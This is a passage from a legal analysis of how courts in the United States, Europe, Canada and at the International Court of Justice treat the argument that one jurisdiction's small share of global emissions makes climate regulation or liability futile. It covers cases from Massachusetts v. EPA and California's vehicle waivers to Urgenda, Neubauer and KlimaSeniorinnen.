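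The second point lets opponents argue that the decision does not protect a rule that avoids much less, or one for which displacement cancels out the gain. But the court relied mainly on the wording of the statute, under which the amount would not matter. It did not rule that 4% is the smallest share that counts as a contribution, because it did not need to. The Supreme Court later agreed to review only whether the vehicle standards also triggered permit requirements for factories and power stations. In Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA (2014), it cut those requirements back and left the endangerment finding in place.

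The court found that the challengers lacked standing to contest two EPA rules that delayed the permit requirements and spared smaller polluters. It reasoned that the rules had not injured them, because striking the rules down would have increased the burden on industry. Some of the states suggested that the resulting disruption would force Congress to change the law, but the judges considered this speculative.

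### Claimants who could not compel action

People who want more regulation have found the Massachusetts decision much harder to rely on. Its limits were visible by 2011, when the Supreme Court decided American Electric Power v. Connecticut. Several states had asked a court to cap emissions from five large electricity companies, which they said produced 2.5% of human emissions worldwide. The eight participating justices divided equally on standing, which left in place a lower court's ruling for the states on that point. They then rejected the claim because Congress had given the job of regulating these emissions to the EPA.

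Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon (2013) is the clearest example of claimants losing because a source's share of emissions was too small. Two environmental groups wanted state and regional agencies to set greenhouse gas limits for Washington's five oil refineries. A trial judge agreed that the law required limits, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the groups had no standing. The refineries produced about 6% of the state's emissions, and the court considered their effect on the climate scientifically indiscernible. It also saw no adequate link between those emissions and the groups' local injuries, such as damage to places where their members spent time.

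The share was about 6%, as in Massachusetts, but of one state's emissions rather than the world's. The Ninth Circuit also noted that the claimants were private groups, not a sovereign state. Almost every refinery in the world would fail the court's test, a weakness it shares with every test that looks at small sources one at a time. The test is also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's acceptance of incremental steps, unless an increment has to reach some minimum size that neither court specified.

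Juliana v. United States (2020) concerned a much larger share of global emissions. Twenty-one young people argued that the federal government was violating their constitutional rights by supporting fossil fuels through subsidies, leases and permits. The Ninth Circuit noted that the United States had produced over a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012 and still produced about 15%. It accepted that the claimants had concrete injuries and that there was at least a genuine dispute about whether the government's policies were a substantial cause of them.

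The claimants lost on redressability, by two votes to one. The majority doubted that ending the government's support for fossil fuels would be enough to relieve their injuries, given their own evidence about how much change was needed. It declined to apply the lenient approach that Massachusetts took to partial relief, because that case had involved a procedural right. But it decided the case on a different ground, holding that no federal court has the power to order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, as the claimants had asked. Judge Staton dissented, arguing that slowing climate change perceptibly would be a real benefit to the claimants, even if the order could not stop it.

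In 2025, 22 young people brought a narrower claim in Montana against three of President Trump's executive orders. According to ELR's digest entry *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), they argued that the orders "unleash" fossil fuel pollution and deprive them of life and liberty without due process. Climate Case Chart's *Lighthiser v. Trump* reports that the trial judge accepted that the orders would make a "meaningful contribution" to carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He still dismissed the case because he thought Juliana ruled out the remedy, which would have meant returning the country's whole energy policy to what it was the day before Trump took office.

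The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), an unpublished decision that generally does not bind later courts. The judges went further than the trial judge by also finding no adequate causal link. Agencies weigh many factors when they approve a coal lease or relax a rule, so the claimants could only speculate that the executive orders caused those decisions. If a court blocked the orders, agencies might make similar decisions under other laws. The judges also thought an injunction would put one trial court in charge of energy policy, and that anyone challenging an agency's decision should do so separately under the procedures Congress had provided.

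The ruling did not depend on the size of American emissions. The Ninth Circuit would presumably have reached the same result if the orders had affected half the world's carbon dioxide. Our Children's Trust, the organisation behind the lawsuit, complained in *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) that the ruling forces young people to fight the policy one agency decision at a time while the harm grows. A challenge to a single coal lease is easier for a court to manage, but it involves a much smaller share of emissions, so Bellon may count against the claimants.

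### Why the tests differ

Suppose an agency estimates that its cement rule will avoid 0.008 °C of warming. If a cement company sues, it has standing because the rule costs it money and a court can remove that cost by cancelling the rule. As the defendant, the agency does not have to show that the rule will make anyone's flooding less severe, only that the statute authorises the rule and that it had adequate reasons. If the statute's wording resembles section 202(a)(1), the small effect on temperature does not make the rule unlawful under Coalition for Responsible Regulation.

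Now suppose the agency refuses to make the rule and the residents of a flood-prone town sue. The avoided warming is still 0.008 °C, but the residents must first establish standing. The Supreme Court has long held that this is substantially harder when the claimant wants the government to regulate somebody else. The residents must then find a law that requires the agency to act.

Judges justify this difference by the separation of powers. Legislators and agencies may decide that a small improvement is worth having, and voters who disagree can remove the politicians responsible. A federal judge who ordered the same improvement would be making a choice that the Constitution leaves to the other branches. The argument is strongest in a case like Juliana, where the judge would have had to oversee a large part of the economy. It is weaker when Congress has already made the choice and the claimants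 only want an agency to follow it.

The residents therefore have the best chance under a statute like the Clean Air Act, which uses the mandatory "shall" and allows people to challenge an agency's refusal to act. Their chances improve if their state sues with them and if they ask the court to make the agency reconsider rather than to reduce the flooding. Massachusetts had all of these advantages and won by one vote.

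## State climate rules inside the US federal market, 2008 to 2026

Massachusetts sued to make the federal government regulate cars, but California wanted to regulate them itself. The futility argument is harder to answer for a state that does this, because the state affects the climate even less than the whole country does, and its rules can raise costs for people in other states who had no vote on them.

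### California's permission to go further

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, so that carmakers would not have to build a different car for each state. It made an exception for California, which had severe smog and had started regulating exhaust before the federal government did. Under section 209(b) of the Clean Air Act, California can ask the EPA to waive the ban, and other states may then copy its standards.

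The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California was unreasonable to judge its standards at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that carmakers lack the time or technology to comply, or that the state "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions". Opponents of a waiver bear the burden of proof. The EPA (2009) counted more than 50 waivers it had granted and only one it had fully refused.

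The one waiver the EPA refused was for greenhouse gases. California adopted limits in 2004 for cars from model year 2009 onwards and asked for a waiver in December 2005. Two years later, the head of the EPA told the state's governor that he would refuse it "in light of the global nature of the problem of climate change" (EPA 2007). According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the agency had never before used the "compelling and extraordinary" condition to deny a waiver.

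The EPA gave its full reasons in *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards* (2008). California's geography and weather trap the fumes from its many cars, so its smog has local causes and local rules are a good way to clear it. But greenhouse gases from the same cars spread around the world, and affect the air over California no differently from those of any comparable source elsewhere. The agency concluded that Congress had allowed separate standards only for problems with local or regional causes.

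The EPA objected that California had no special reason to be the one cutting emissions, which is not quite the same as arguing that the cuts would be futile. It said it was not judging how much California would benefit from the standards, and its reasoning implies that a tonne cut in California helps the state as much as a tonne cut in China.

The agency's second reason was that climate change would not affect California very differently from the rest of the country. More than a dozen other states had supported the waiver by describing the floods, storms and heat they themselves expected. The EPA suggested that these comments might show that California's situation was not extraordinary. Under that reasoning, a state has a weaker claim to act against a harm that threatens more people.

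### One standard or the whole programme

In July 2009, after a change of president, the EPA (2009) granted the waiver. It returned to its 1984 reading of the law, under which California must need its own vehicle programme as a whole, not each standard within it. California still needed a programme because it still had smog.

The best support for this reading is a change Congress made in 1977, which allows California to set some standards weaker than the federal ones if its standards as a whole are at least as protective. California could hardly "need" a weaker standard, taken alone, to deal with extraordinary conditions. In its 2008 decision, the EPA answered that California had wanted looser limits on carbon monoxide so that carmakers could meet tighter ones on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. The looser limits were therefore part of the effort against smog, and the agency could look at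 each pollution problem separately even if it did not look at each standard. But in 2009 the agency pointed out that the statute contains no instruction to read the same words differently for local and global pollution.

The 2009 reading fits the text better, but it makes the condition very easy to meet. Under it, California can regulate vehicle emissions for almost any environmental reason as long as Los Angeles has smog. The EPA replied that the air might one day improve enough for the state to lose its waiver.

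Carmakers also argued that California could not "need" standards that would have no perceptible effect on its temperature. California expected the standards to cut 155,200 tons of emissions a day by 2030, or 27% of what its cars and light trucks would otherwise emit. If the cuts were all carbon dioxide, a year at that rate would avoid less than 0.00003 °C of warming by the IPCC's estimate.

The EPA held that California did not have to show any particular effect on the climate. Even if the statute required some connection, the standards would need only "a rational relationship to contributing to amelioration" of the state's air pollution. The agency said it owed great deference to California's view that an "incremental, directional improvement" was worth having. It also noted that heat worsens smog, the problem Congress had in mind in 1967, so slower warming would help with that too.

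Consultants for the carmakers predicted that the standards would increase smog-forming emissions, because people would keep older, dirtier cars for longer and drive efficient new ones more. California had done its own analysis and expected those emissions to fall slightly. The EPA granted the waiver without claiming to know which forecast was right, because the carmakers had not produced clear and compelling evidence that California's was unreasonable.

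In 2019, the EPA withdrew the part of a later waiver that covered California's greenhouse gas standards and its requirement that carmakers sell some zero-emission vehicles. DieselNet's *US EPA withdraws CAA preemption waiver for California GHG and ZEV programs* lists the EPA's reasons: climate change and its causes were not particular to California, and the standards would not provide a remedy particular to the state. The last reason would rule out even a standard that worked perfectly, because a cut in greenhouse gases helps everyone, so it is not a claim that the standards would be futile, though it sounds like one.

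The EPA (2022) restored the waiver and returned to the whole-programme reading. It noted that it had never withdrawn a waiver before 2019 and that twelve other states had adopted one or both of the standards involved.

The EPA changed its interpretation four times in fourteen years, although Congress did not change the statute's words. In 2008 the agency claimed deference under Chevron because the words were ambiguous. Since Loper Bright, courts no longer defer to an agency for that reason. The 1984 reading may also carry less weight than its age suggests, because the EPA has twice abandoned it in decisions on greenhouse gases.

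### The courts, then Congress

Ohio, other states and several fuel producers challenged the 2022 decision. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the fuel producers without deciding what "need" means, because they had not shown that cancelling the waiver would help them. Carmakers had told the court, according to JD Supra, that they were already selling cleaner fleets than California required, so the rule seemed to make no difference.

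The court did rule on the states' constitutional claim that Congress may not give California a power it denies to other states. Courthouse News reported that the states' lawyer called this unequal treatment especially troubling if California, apart from its smog, faced the same climate problems as everyone else. The judges held that Congress can override some states' vehicle programmes and leave others in place.

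In Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA (2025), the Supreme Court reversed, by seven votes to two, the ruling that fuel producers lacked standing to sue. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that California's standards were meant to reduce the use of petrol, so cancelling them would probably bring the producers some extra sales, and even one dollar would be enough for standing. He also asked why the EPA and California were defending the standards if they changed nothing. The Court did not decide whether the waiver was lawful, but its decision makes it risky for a state to tell a court that its climate rule hardly affects the market.

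Congress then acted under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent agency rule with simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature, and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions disapproving three newer California waivers, including one for a plan to end sales of most new petrol cars by 2035. GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian had both said that waivers are not rules, so the Act does not cover them. California and other states sued.

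On 12 June 2026 the EPA announced that four older waivers, the earliest from 2009, were also rules and that it was sending them to Congress. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* reports that California sued ten days later, and that on 2 September a federal judge in Washington, Beryl Howell, ordered the EPA to restore the waivers' earlier status while the case continued. Random Lengths News' *Court Stops Trump’s EPA From Trying To Kill California’s Clean Air Regulations* (2026) quotes her main objection, that the waivers "explicitly state that they are not rules".

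The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit, where it argued in late October that Howell had intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg 2026). Days later, oil and gas groups told the court that the law bars judges from reviewing the matter (Setty 2026).

These appeals are about procedure. If the EPA wins, Congress could cancel the waivers without deciding whether California needs climate standards or whether they do any good. Congress could also repeal section 209(b) by ordinary legislation, though that would usually take 60 votes in the Senate.

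### When Congress has said nothing

The Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories, so a state needs no waiver to regulate cement kilns. A cement company challenging those limits would have to rely on the Constitution instead. The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and judges have long inferred from it that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

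A state law that discriminates against businesses from other states almost always fails in court. In Philadelphia v. New Jersey (1978), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on waste from other states because its landfills still accepted the same kind of waste from its own residents. A state that limited emissions from imported cement but not from cement made in the state would probably lose for the same reason.

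A state law that treats everyone alike is also invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The Supreme Court set this test in Pike v. Bruce Church (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its melons in Arizona so that the crates would carry the state's name. The Court ruled for the company, which packed the melons 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new packing plant.

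Minnesota's ban on plastic milk containers passed this test. The Court considered the burden on plastics makers in other states relatively minor and thought that saving energy and reducing waste justified it.

A third possible limit, on regulating outside the state, threatened climate laws more. In Healy v. Beer Institute (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required brewers to declare that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states. The law made it hard for brewers to offer a discount across the border. The Court also suggested more broadly that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business wholly beyond its borders. Read literally, that could rule out many laws on goods whose emissions occur where they are made.

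### Ethanol from the Midwest

In Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey (2013), the Ninth Circuit applied these limits to a California rule that required fuel suppliers to cut the average carbon intensity of their products by 10% by 2020. Carbon intensity covered the emissions from producing, transporting and burning a fuel. Under the state's standard figures, corn ethanol from the Midwest often scored worse than similar ethanol from California, partly because Midwestern distilleries used more coal-fired electricity and their ethanol travelled further. Farmers and ethanol producers sued, and a trial judge found that California was both discriminating against out-of-state fuel and regulating other states.

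The Ninth Circuit disagreed. The majority held that the scores depended on emissions and not on origin as such. Brazilian sugar cane ethanol, for example, travelled furthest but could score better than Californian corn ethanol. The majority also held that the rule did not control anyone outside the state, because a distillery in Iowa could keep using coal and sell its ethanol elsewhere. Judge Murguia, dissenting in part, thought the ethanol figures did discriminate because they assigned different values to fuels according to where they came from.

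The majority observed that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in Iowa or Brazil harms Californians as much as one emitted in Sacramento. The EPA had used the same fact in 2008 to argue that California had no special reason to regulate, but the majority used it to explain why California had to count emissions beyond its borders. If the state had counted only emissions within California, a producer could have improved its score by moving its distillery to Nevada.

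Counting every stage of production does not fully prevent displacement. A company with one clean distillery and one dirty one can send the clean ethanol to California and the rest to other states, leaving total emissions the same. This is a serious policy objection to the rule, but in court it matters mainly under Pike, where it reduces the benefit a state can claim. The Ninth Circuit left the Pike question to the trial judge, and the challengers eventually lost.

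### Pigs and the nine justices

The Supreme Court reconsidered much of this law in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, and from those pigs' offspring. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import almost all of it from other states. Producers said compliance would raise farmers' costs by more than 9%. They conceded that the ban did not discriminate, but argued that it controlled farming in other states and failed the Pike test.

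All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has effects outside the state. Justice Gorsuch explained that the Connecticut beer case and others like it concerned states that favored their own businesses or consumers over those elsewhere. He noted that many ordinary state laws influence behavior in other states, and that environmental laws often determine where companies build factories. A state could ban the sale of high-emission cement within its borders, though it still could not order a foreign kiln with no connection to the state to cut emissions.

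The justices disagreed on Pike, and their votes turned on two separate points:

| Justices | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate trade? | Can judges weigh that burden against a moral benefit? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back for weighing |

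Five justices thought the alleged burden was substantial, and six thought judges could weigh economic costs against other kinds of benefit. But only four held both views, so the producers lost five to four. Gorsuch compared the task to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy, and thought voters should make such choices. Chief Justice Roberts replied that judges often have to balance interests that have no common measure.

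Manne, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, describe the ruling as a retreat by the courts and urge the federal government to rely more on federal statutes that override state laws. Their organisation wants fewer state rules with national effects. They are right that the ruling makes such rules harder to challenge, but it did not abolish the Pike test. A company with better evidence of its costs could still win a challenge to a state climate or AI law.

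Courts may be more likely to strike down a state climate law than the pork law, because economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of emissions in dollars. Justice Barrett voted to uphold the pork law only because she thought judges could not weigh its moral benefit against financial costs. If a state defends its cement law by the damage it prevents, the costs and benefits are both in dollars, and her objection largely no longer applies.

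### Is a global benefit a local one?

Suppose a state's ban on high-emission cement prevents 5 million tonnes of emissions a year. At $80 of damage a tonne, it avoids $400 million of damage worldwide. If the state suffers 0.5% of the world's climate damage, its residents gain only $2 million. Suppose the ban costs producers in other states $100 million. The law looks reasonable if the worldwide benefit counts, but if only the residents' gain counts, the cost is 50 times the benefit and could well be "clearly excessive".

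The Supreme Court hasn't decided how to count a benefit of this kind. The word "local" in Pike favours the smaller figure. Another good reason to use that figure is that Congress can weigh costs and benefits across the whole country, while state legislators answer only to their own voters.

Using the smaller figure can stop every state from adopting a rule that would make them all better off. If each of the 50 states counted only its own gains, each might find that its own law was not worth the cost, even though all 50 laws together would benefit every state. The usual answer is that Congress should legislate, but the dormant Commerce Clause applies when Congress has not done so.

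The state could also rely on Ross. Most of the pigs lived outside California, but the justices who upheld the law did not dismiss the voters' interest in keeping meat they considered cruel out of their own shops. The state could similarly argue that it does not want its own purchases to add to global warming. The WTO panel on palm oil accepted something close to this when it treated the EU's limits as regulation of European demand. The state would probably have to describe the benefit as partly moral, which brings back the argument over whether judges can weigh it. It should also cite any cleaner air around its own kilns, which is clearly a local benefit.

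One state's rule can also spread to other states. Manne and colleagues report that 17 other states and the District of Columbia have adopted California's vehicle standards, and that together they make up more than 40% of the American car market. They consider this a reason to restrain California, because it creates something like a national standard without a national vote. But it also bears on whether California's rule is futile, because it is evidence that the rule's effect is much larger than the state's own share of emissions.

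### Montana's small share

Montana tried to use its small share of global emissions as a defence when its own residents sued. Its 1972 constitution guarantees a right to "a clean and healthful environment", which the US Constitution does not. In 2020, 16 children and teenagers sued the state. The case came to focus mainly on a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines and power stations.

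Montana argued in Held v. Montana (2024) that the claimants had no case because the climate would be no different even if the state stopped all its emissions. It said that their injuries came from the whole world's emissions, so no order to Montana could relieve them.

At trial, an expert for the claimants counted the coal, oil and gas that the state extracted, processed and transported, as well as the fuel that Montanans burned. His total was about 166 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly as much as the Netherlands emits. Counting only the fuel burned within Montana would have given a total several times smaller. The judge found that the state's contribution was globally significant and not de minimis.

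The Montana Supreme Court ruled six to one for the young claimants, and its decision did not depend on which count was right. Chief Justice McGrath compared the state's argument to the excuse that everyone else is jumping off a bridge, and wrote that the constitution's drafters would not have let Montana pollute just because the rest of the world did. The constitution gave the claimants a right against their own state, which they could enforce without showing that anyone else would act. Justice Rice dissented because he thought the claimants had suffered no injury different from the general public's and had not challenged any particular project.

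This approach to standing is much more generous than that of the federal courts, but the remedy was narrow. The trial judge had already dismissed a request for a plan to reduce the state's emissions. After the final ruling, agencies could no longer ignore greenhouse gases in their reviews, but they did not have to refuse a permit to a coal mine. In 2025 the legislature told agencies to leave out emissions upstream and downstream of a project. For a coal mine, that excludes the carbon dioxide from burning the coal, which is usually most of the total.

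## Climate duties before courts outside the United States, 2015 to 2026

Montana's young claimants could rely on a right to a healthful environment in their state's constitution. Courts outside the United States have had to address the small-share argument under human rights treaties, constitutions without such a right, and ordinary negligence law.

Suppose the residents of a flood-prone town sue a country that emits 2% of the world's carbon dioxide. The court must decide whether the state owes them a duty to cut emissions, whether a breach of that duty caused their harm, and what it can order the state to do. At each stage, the state can argue that its share of emissions is too small. European states have usually lost this argument on duty, while in Australia the state has won it on causation.

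### Urgenda and half a per cent

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation that campaigns for sustainability, sued the Netherlands on behalf of the country's residents. It wanted emissions in 2020 to be 25% to 40% lower than in 1990. The government had aimed for a 30% cut until 2011, when it adopted its part of an EU-wide target of 20% instead. Both sides accepted that climate change was dangerous and agreed on the cuts needed by 2050, but they disagreed about how fast to cut emissions before then.

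The state pointed out that the Netherlands produced only about 0.5% of the world's greenhouse gases. It calculated that meeting Urgenda's demand would cut emissions by at most 49 million tonnes by 2020, or 0.09% of the world total. At the IPCC's rate of warming per tonne, that would avoid about 0.00002 °C of warming.

The Hague District Court ruled for Urgenda in 2015 under Dutch tort law, which requires people to take care not to endanger others. It used criteria from a 1965 case about a café customer who fell through an open cellar hatch: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be and how hard it is to prevent. The court's answer to the Netherlands' small share of global emissions was that every country must cut emissions as far as it can because the problem is global, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Court rules Netherlands must take more action to reduce greenhouse gas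 emissions*. The court also cited a 1988 case in which Dutch growers sued French potash mines for putting salt into the Rhine. The mines were one source of salt among many, and were liable for their part of the damage. However, their share of the salt was far larger than the Dutch share of global emissions, which was 0.5%.

The appeal court upheld the order in 2018 but based it on the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 of the Convention protects life, and Article 8 protects private and family life. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) agreed that these articles oblige the state to do "its part" against dangerous climate change.

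Partial responsibility means that each country answers for its own part. The judges found this idea in the UN climate convention, which requires all countries to act according to their responsibilities and means, and in the rule that states must not harm one another's territory. They also quoted an international commentary on several states that pollute the same river, where each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. Many countries have similar rules for private polluters.

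The judges gave two reasons for rejecting the small-share argument itself. The first was that any country could use it to escape responsibility by pointing to the others, so all countries are most likely to contribute if none can use it. This is the legal form of Rahmstorf's reply to Merz. A Dutch court cannot make China do anything, so the reasoning depends on courts elsewhere adopting it too.

The second reason was that the world can emit only a limited further amount of carbon dioxide before warming passes a given level, and every cut leaves more of this carbon budget unused. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands concluded that "no reduction is negligible" and cited Massachusetts v. EPA. This conclusion is correct under the proportional model, as long as nobody else uses the part of the budget that the Dutch leave.

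### The waterbed and the leak

The state argued that other countries would do that. Power stations and heavy industry belong to the EU's emissions trading system, which caps their total emissions. If the cap is 100 tonnes and a Dutch power station closes, saving 5 tonnes, a factory in Poland can buy the unused allowances and emit the 5 tonnes instead. This is known as the waterbed effect. In the earlier notation, d equals 1 and the Dutch cut does not reduce total emissions.

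The appeal court answered that other member states had their own duty to cut emissions and that nobody could assume they would do less than the Netherlands, which was behind Germany, Britain, Denmark, Sweden and France. This answer is rather weak, because companies buy the allowances and can use up the cap however responsibly their governments behave. The court had better reason to doubt that companies would use the whole cap. The system had a large surplus of allowances, and a 2018 reform provided for cancelling part of it from 2023. The order also covered the country's total emissions, so the state could make cuts outside the trading system, in transport, buildings or farming.

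The state also warned that companies would move to countries with laxer rules. The appeal court rejected this in a few lines because the state had offered no evidence for it. Urgenda did not have to prove that companies would stay. It makes sense for the state to carry this burden, since a government knows more about its industries than a campaign group does. A government with a good study of its cement industry, for example, might do better with the same argument.

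### How a share became a percentage

After finding that a country must do its part, a court still has to decide how much the country must do. The 25% figure came from a 2007 IPCC report. In one scenario that gave a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2 °C, developed countries had to cut their emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020. Governments repeated this range at successive climate conferences.

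The state objected that the range was never legally binding and applied to developed countries as a group. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands replied that the climate treaties make countries individually responsible, and that the state had not explained why a rich country with high emissions per person should do less than the average. The Netherlands was the world's 34th-largest emitter, but only nine of the 33 countries with larger total emissions emitted more per person. Its own plans for 2030, extended back in a straight line, implied a 28% cut by 2020.

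The judges set the Dutch share at the lowest point of a widely endorsed range, rather than calculating it from first principles, and required the state to justify doing less. That makes the number defensible but leaves open how to set a share for countries to which no such range applies.

On remedy, the state argued that a court may not tell parliament what laws to pass. The judges agreed that they could not order legislation with specific content, but held that they could order a result and leave the choice of measures to the politicians. By the time of the 2018 appeal, forecasters expected emissions to be cut by 23%, with a range of 19% to 27%, so the order served mainly to guard against a shortfall. The actual cut was just over 25%, helped by the pandemic.

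### Trust between countries, and between provinces

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar conclusion in Neubauer (2021) without requiring a specific percentage cut. A 2019 law required Germany to cut emissions by 55% by 2030 but included very little for later years. Several groups of mostly young people, including some from Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged the law.

The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The court held that this includes a duty to work towards climate neutrality, even though no state can stop climate change alone. It argued that Germany's dependence on other states gives it all the more reason to act, because states will cut their emissions only if they trust others to do so, and Germany cannot build that trust by pointing to its own small share of global emissions. The court therefore found that the constitution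 requires national cuts as well as international negotiation.

Garcia-Gibson makes the same claim as a matter of ethics. The court treated trust as something a responsible government must take into account, but it did not try to measure how far other governments would respond. A sceptic could fairly ask how often a German statute has changed another government's plans.

The complainants won because of the restrictions Germany would later have to impose on them. An official advisory council had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards as its share of limiting warming to 1.75 °C. The 2019 law would have allowed the country to emit nearly all of this by 2030, so people who were young in 2021 would have faced drastic limits on how they live. The court rejected the argument that Germany was failing to protect the complainants from heat and floods, because it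 thought the legislature had acted within its discretion.

This reasoning avoids the causation problem because a future German ban on petrol or gas heating would be entirely Germany's doing, whereas nobody can trace a flood to Germany's 2% of global emissions. It assumes that Germany will keep to its emissions budget, since a government that ignored its target in 2035 would impose no such restrictions. The court ordered the legislature to regulate the period after 2030 in more detail by the end of 2022. Parliament acted within months, raising the 2030 target to 65% and bringing climate neutrality forward to 2045.

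The Supreme Court of Canada considered provinces' small shares of global emissions in References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act (2021). A 2018 federal law set a minimum carbon price and applied it in any province whose own system was too weak. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta argued that carbon pricing was a provincial matter. The federal parliament can legislate on matters of national concern, and one test is whether a province's refusal to cooperate would seriously harm people outside it.

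Six of the nine judges upheld the law. Chief Justice Wagner noted that between 2005 and 2016, emissions increases in Alberta and Saskatchewan had cancelled most of Ontario's cuts. He rejected the suggestion that one province's emissions cause no identifiable harm elsewhere, since the same could be said of every source in the world. A province that did nothing would also weaken Canada's position when it asked other countries to act, the same point about trust made in the German case.

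The EPA had reasoned in 2008 that a global problem was not California's to address. In Canada, the global nature of the problem strengthened the federal government's case, because no province could protect itself from the inaction of the others. Justices Brown and Rowe warned in dissent that this logic would let the federal government set minimum standards for almost anything the provinces regulate. The majority said that Canada had the power to price carbon, not that it had a duty to do so. In 2025 a new government ended the carbon charge for consumers but kept carbon pricing for large industrial emitters.

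### A real prospect of less harm

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe, issued its first major climate rulings on 9 April 2024. In one case, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that heatwaves endangered them and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Switzerland emits about 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gases.

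In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the association on Article 8 by 16 votes to 1. Like the Dutch judges, it held that each state has its own share of responsibility, set by its own capabilities and not by what other states do. In response to what it called the "drop in the ocean" argument, it held that a claimant need not show that the harm would have been avoided if the state had acted. It is enough that reasonable measures the state did not take could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

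The test comes from child abuse cases in which social workers or schools had ignored warning signs. Nobody could prove that a visit would have stopped the abuser, but there was a fair chance that it would have. By contrast, if Switzerland had halved its emissions of roughly 45 million tonnes a year for a decade, the world would be about 0.0001 °C cooler, and it is hard to call that a real prospect of saving any particular woman from a heatwave. Such a cut can meet the test only if "mitigating the harm" includes reducing it very slightly for a great many people. The court evidently thought it did, but did not say how slight a reduction would be enough.

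The court was stricter about who could complain. It rejected the individual applications of four of the women because they had not shown a particularly intense exposure to harm. The association could sue for its members without proving that any of them met this standard. The state must therefore take measures that would reduce the risk to the population, but few individuals can bring a complaint about how its emissions harmed them.

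The judges also counted the emissions released abroad in making goods that Switzerland imports. By one estimate, these emissions made up about 70% of the country's total footprint in 2015. When imports are counted, a state does not reduce its footprint just because its cement works move to another country and sell the cement back.

The court found that Switzerland had breached Article 8 because it had not quantified a national carbon budget or an equivalent limit, had gaps in its targets and had missed an earlier target. It let Switzerland choose the remedy, under the supervision of the other member governments. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* records that in August 2024 the Swiss government criticised the ruling and claimed that its policies already complied.

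Judge Eicke, the only dissenter, thought his colleagues had in effect created a new right and might distract governments from making policy by drawing them into litigation.

On the same day, the court dismissed a complaint by six young people from Portugal against their own country and 32 others. The six had not first gone to the Portuguese courts, and the other states had no jurisdiction over them. This supports the Dutch reasoning on partial responsibility, because claimants generally cannot bring all the emitters before one court.

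### Due diligence at the International Court of Justice

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, gave the UN General Assembly a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but national courts take them seriously. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025).

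The judges held that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, in addition to their duties under the climate treaties. The standard is due diligence, so a state must use the means it has but isn't responsible for the outcome. Foster (2025) summarises the standard as doing one's utmost. A state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them, use the best available science, take precautions against uncertain dangers and supervise private companies. The standard is higher for rich countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments write their own targets, but the court held that each target must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the treaty's temperature goal.

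A small marginal effect is therefore no defence to a claim of breach. The 2% country meets its duty if it enacts strong laws, even if the world still warms by 3 °C, and breaches it if it does nothing, even if every other country acts and warming stops at 1.5 °C. The judges also accepted that significant harm can result from many acts together, so a state cannot look only at its own emissions and call the risk minor.

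A state that wants compensation must prove causation, meaning a sufficiently direct and certain link between the unlawful conduct and the damage. It must show first that climate change caused the event, such as a flood, or the longer trend, and then how far the damage can be attributed to a particular state. The court accepted that this link is more tenuous than for local pollution but said it was not impossible to establish, and noted that scientists can calculate each country's total contribution to emissions.

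The opinion gave no formula for calculating how much a defendant owes for its contribution. Suppose a flood made worse by climate change causes $1 billion of damage, and the defendant accounted for 2% of the emissions. If a quarter of those emissions exceeded what due diligence allowed, the defendant would owe 0.5% of the damage, or $5 million, under a proportional rule. But another judge could require proof that the excess made an identifiable difference to the flood, and without it the defendant would pay nothing. The opinion is compatible with either approach. Foster's description of it as a sketch of a pathway for proving causation seems about right.

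### Oil licences and a Caribbean island

In 2016 Norway gave oil companies licences to explore new areas of the Barents Sea. Environmental groups and young Norwegians complained that the government had not first studied how burning any oil found there, mostly abroad, would affect the climate. They lost in Norway's Supreme Court in 2020 and in the European Court of Human Rights in October 2025.

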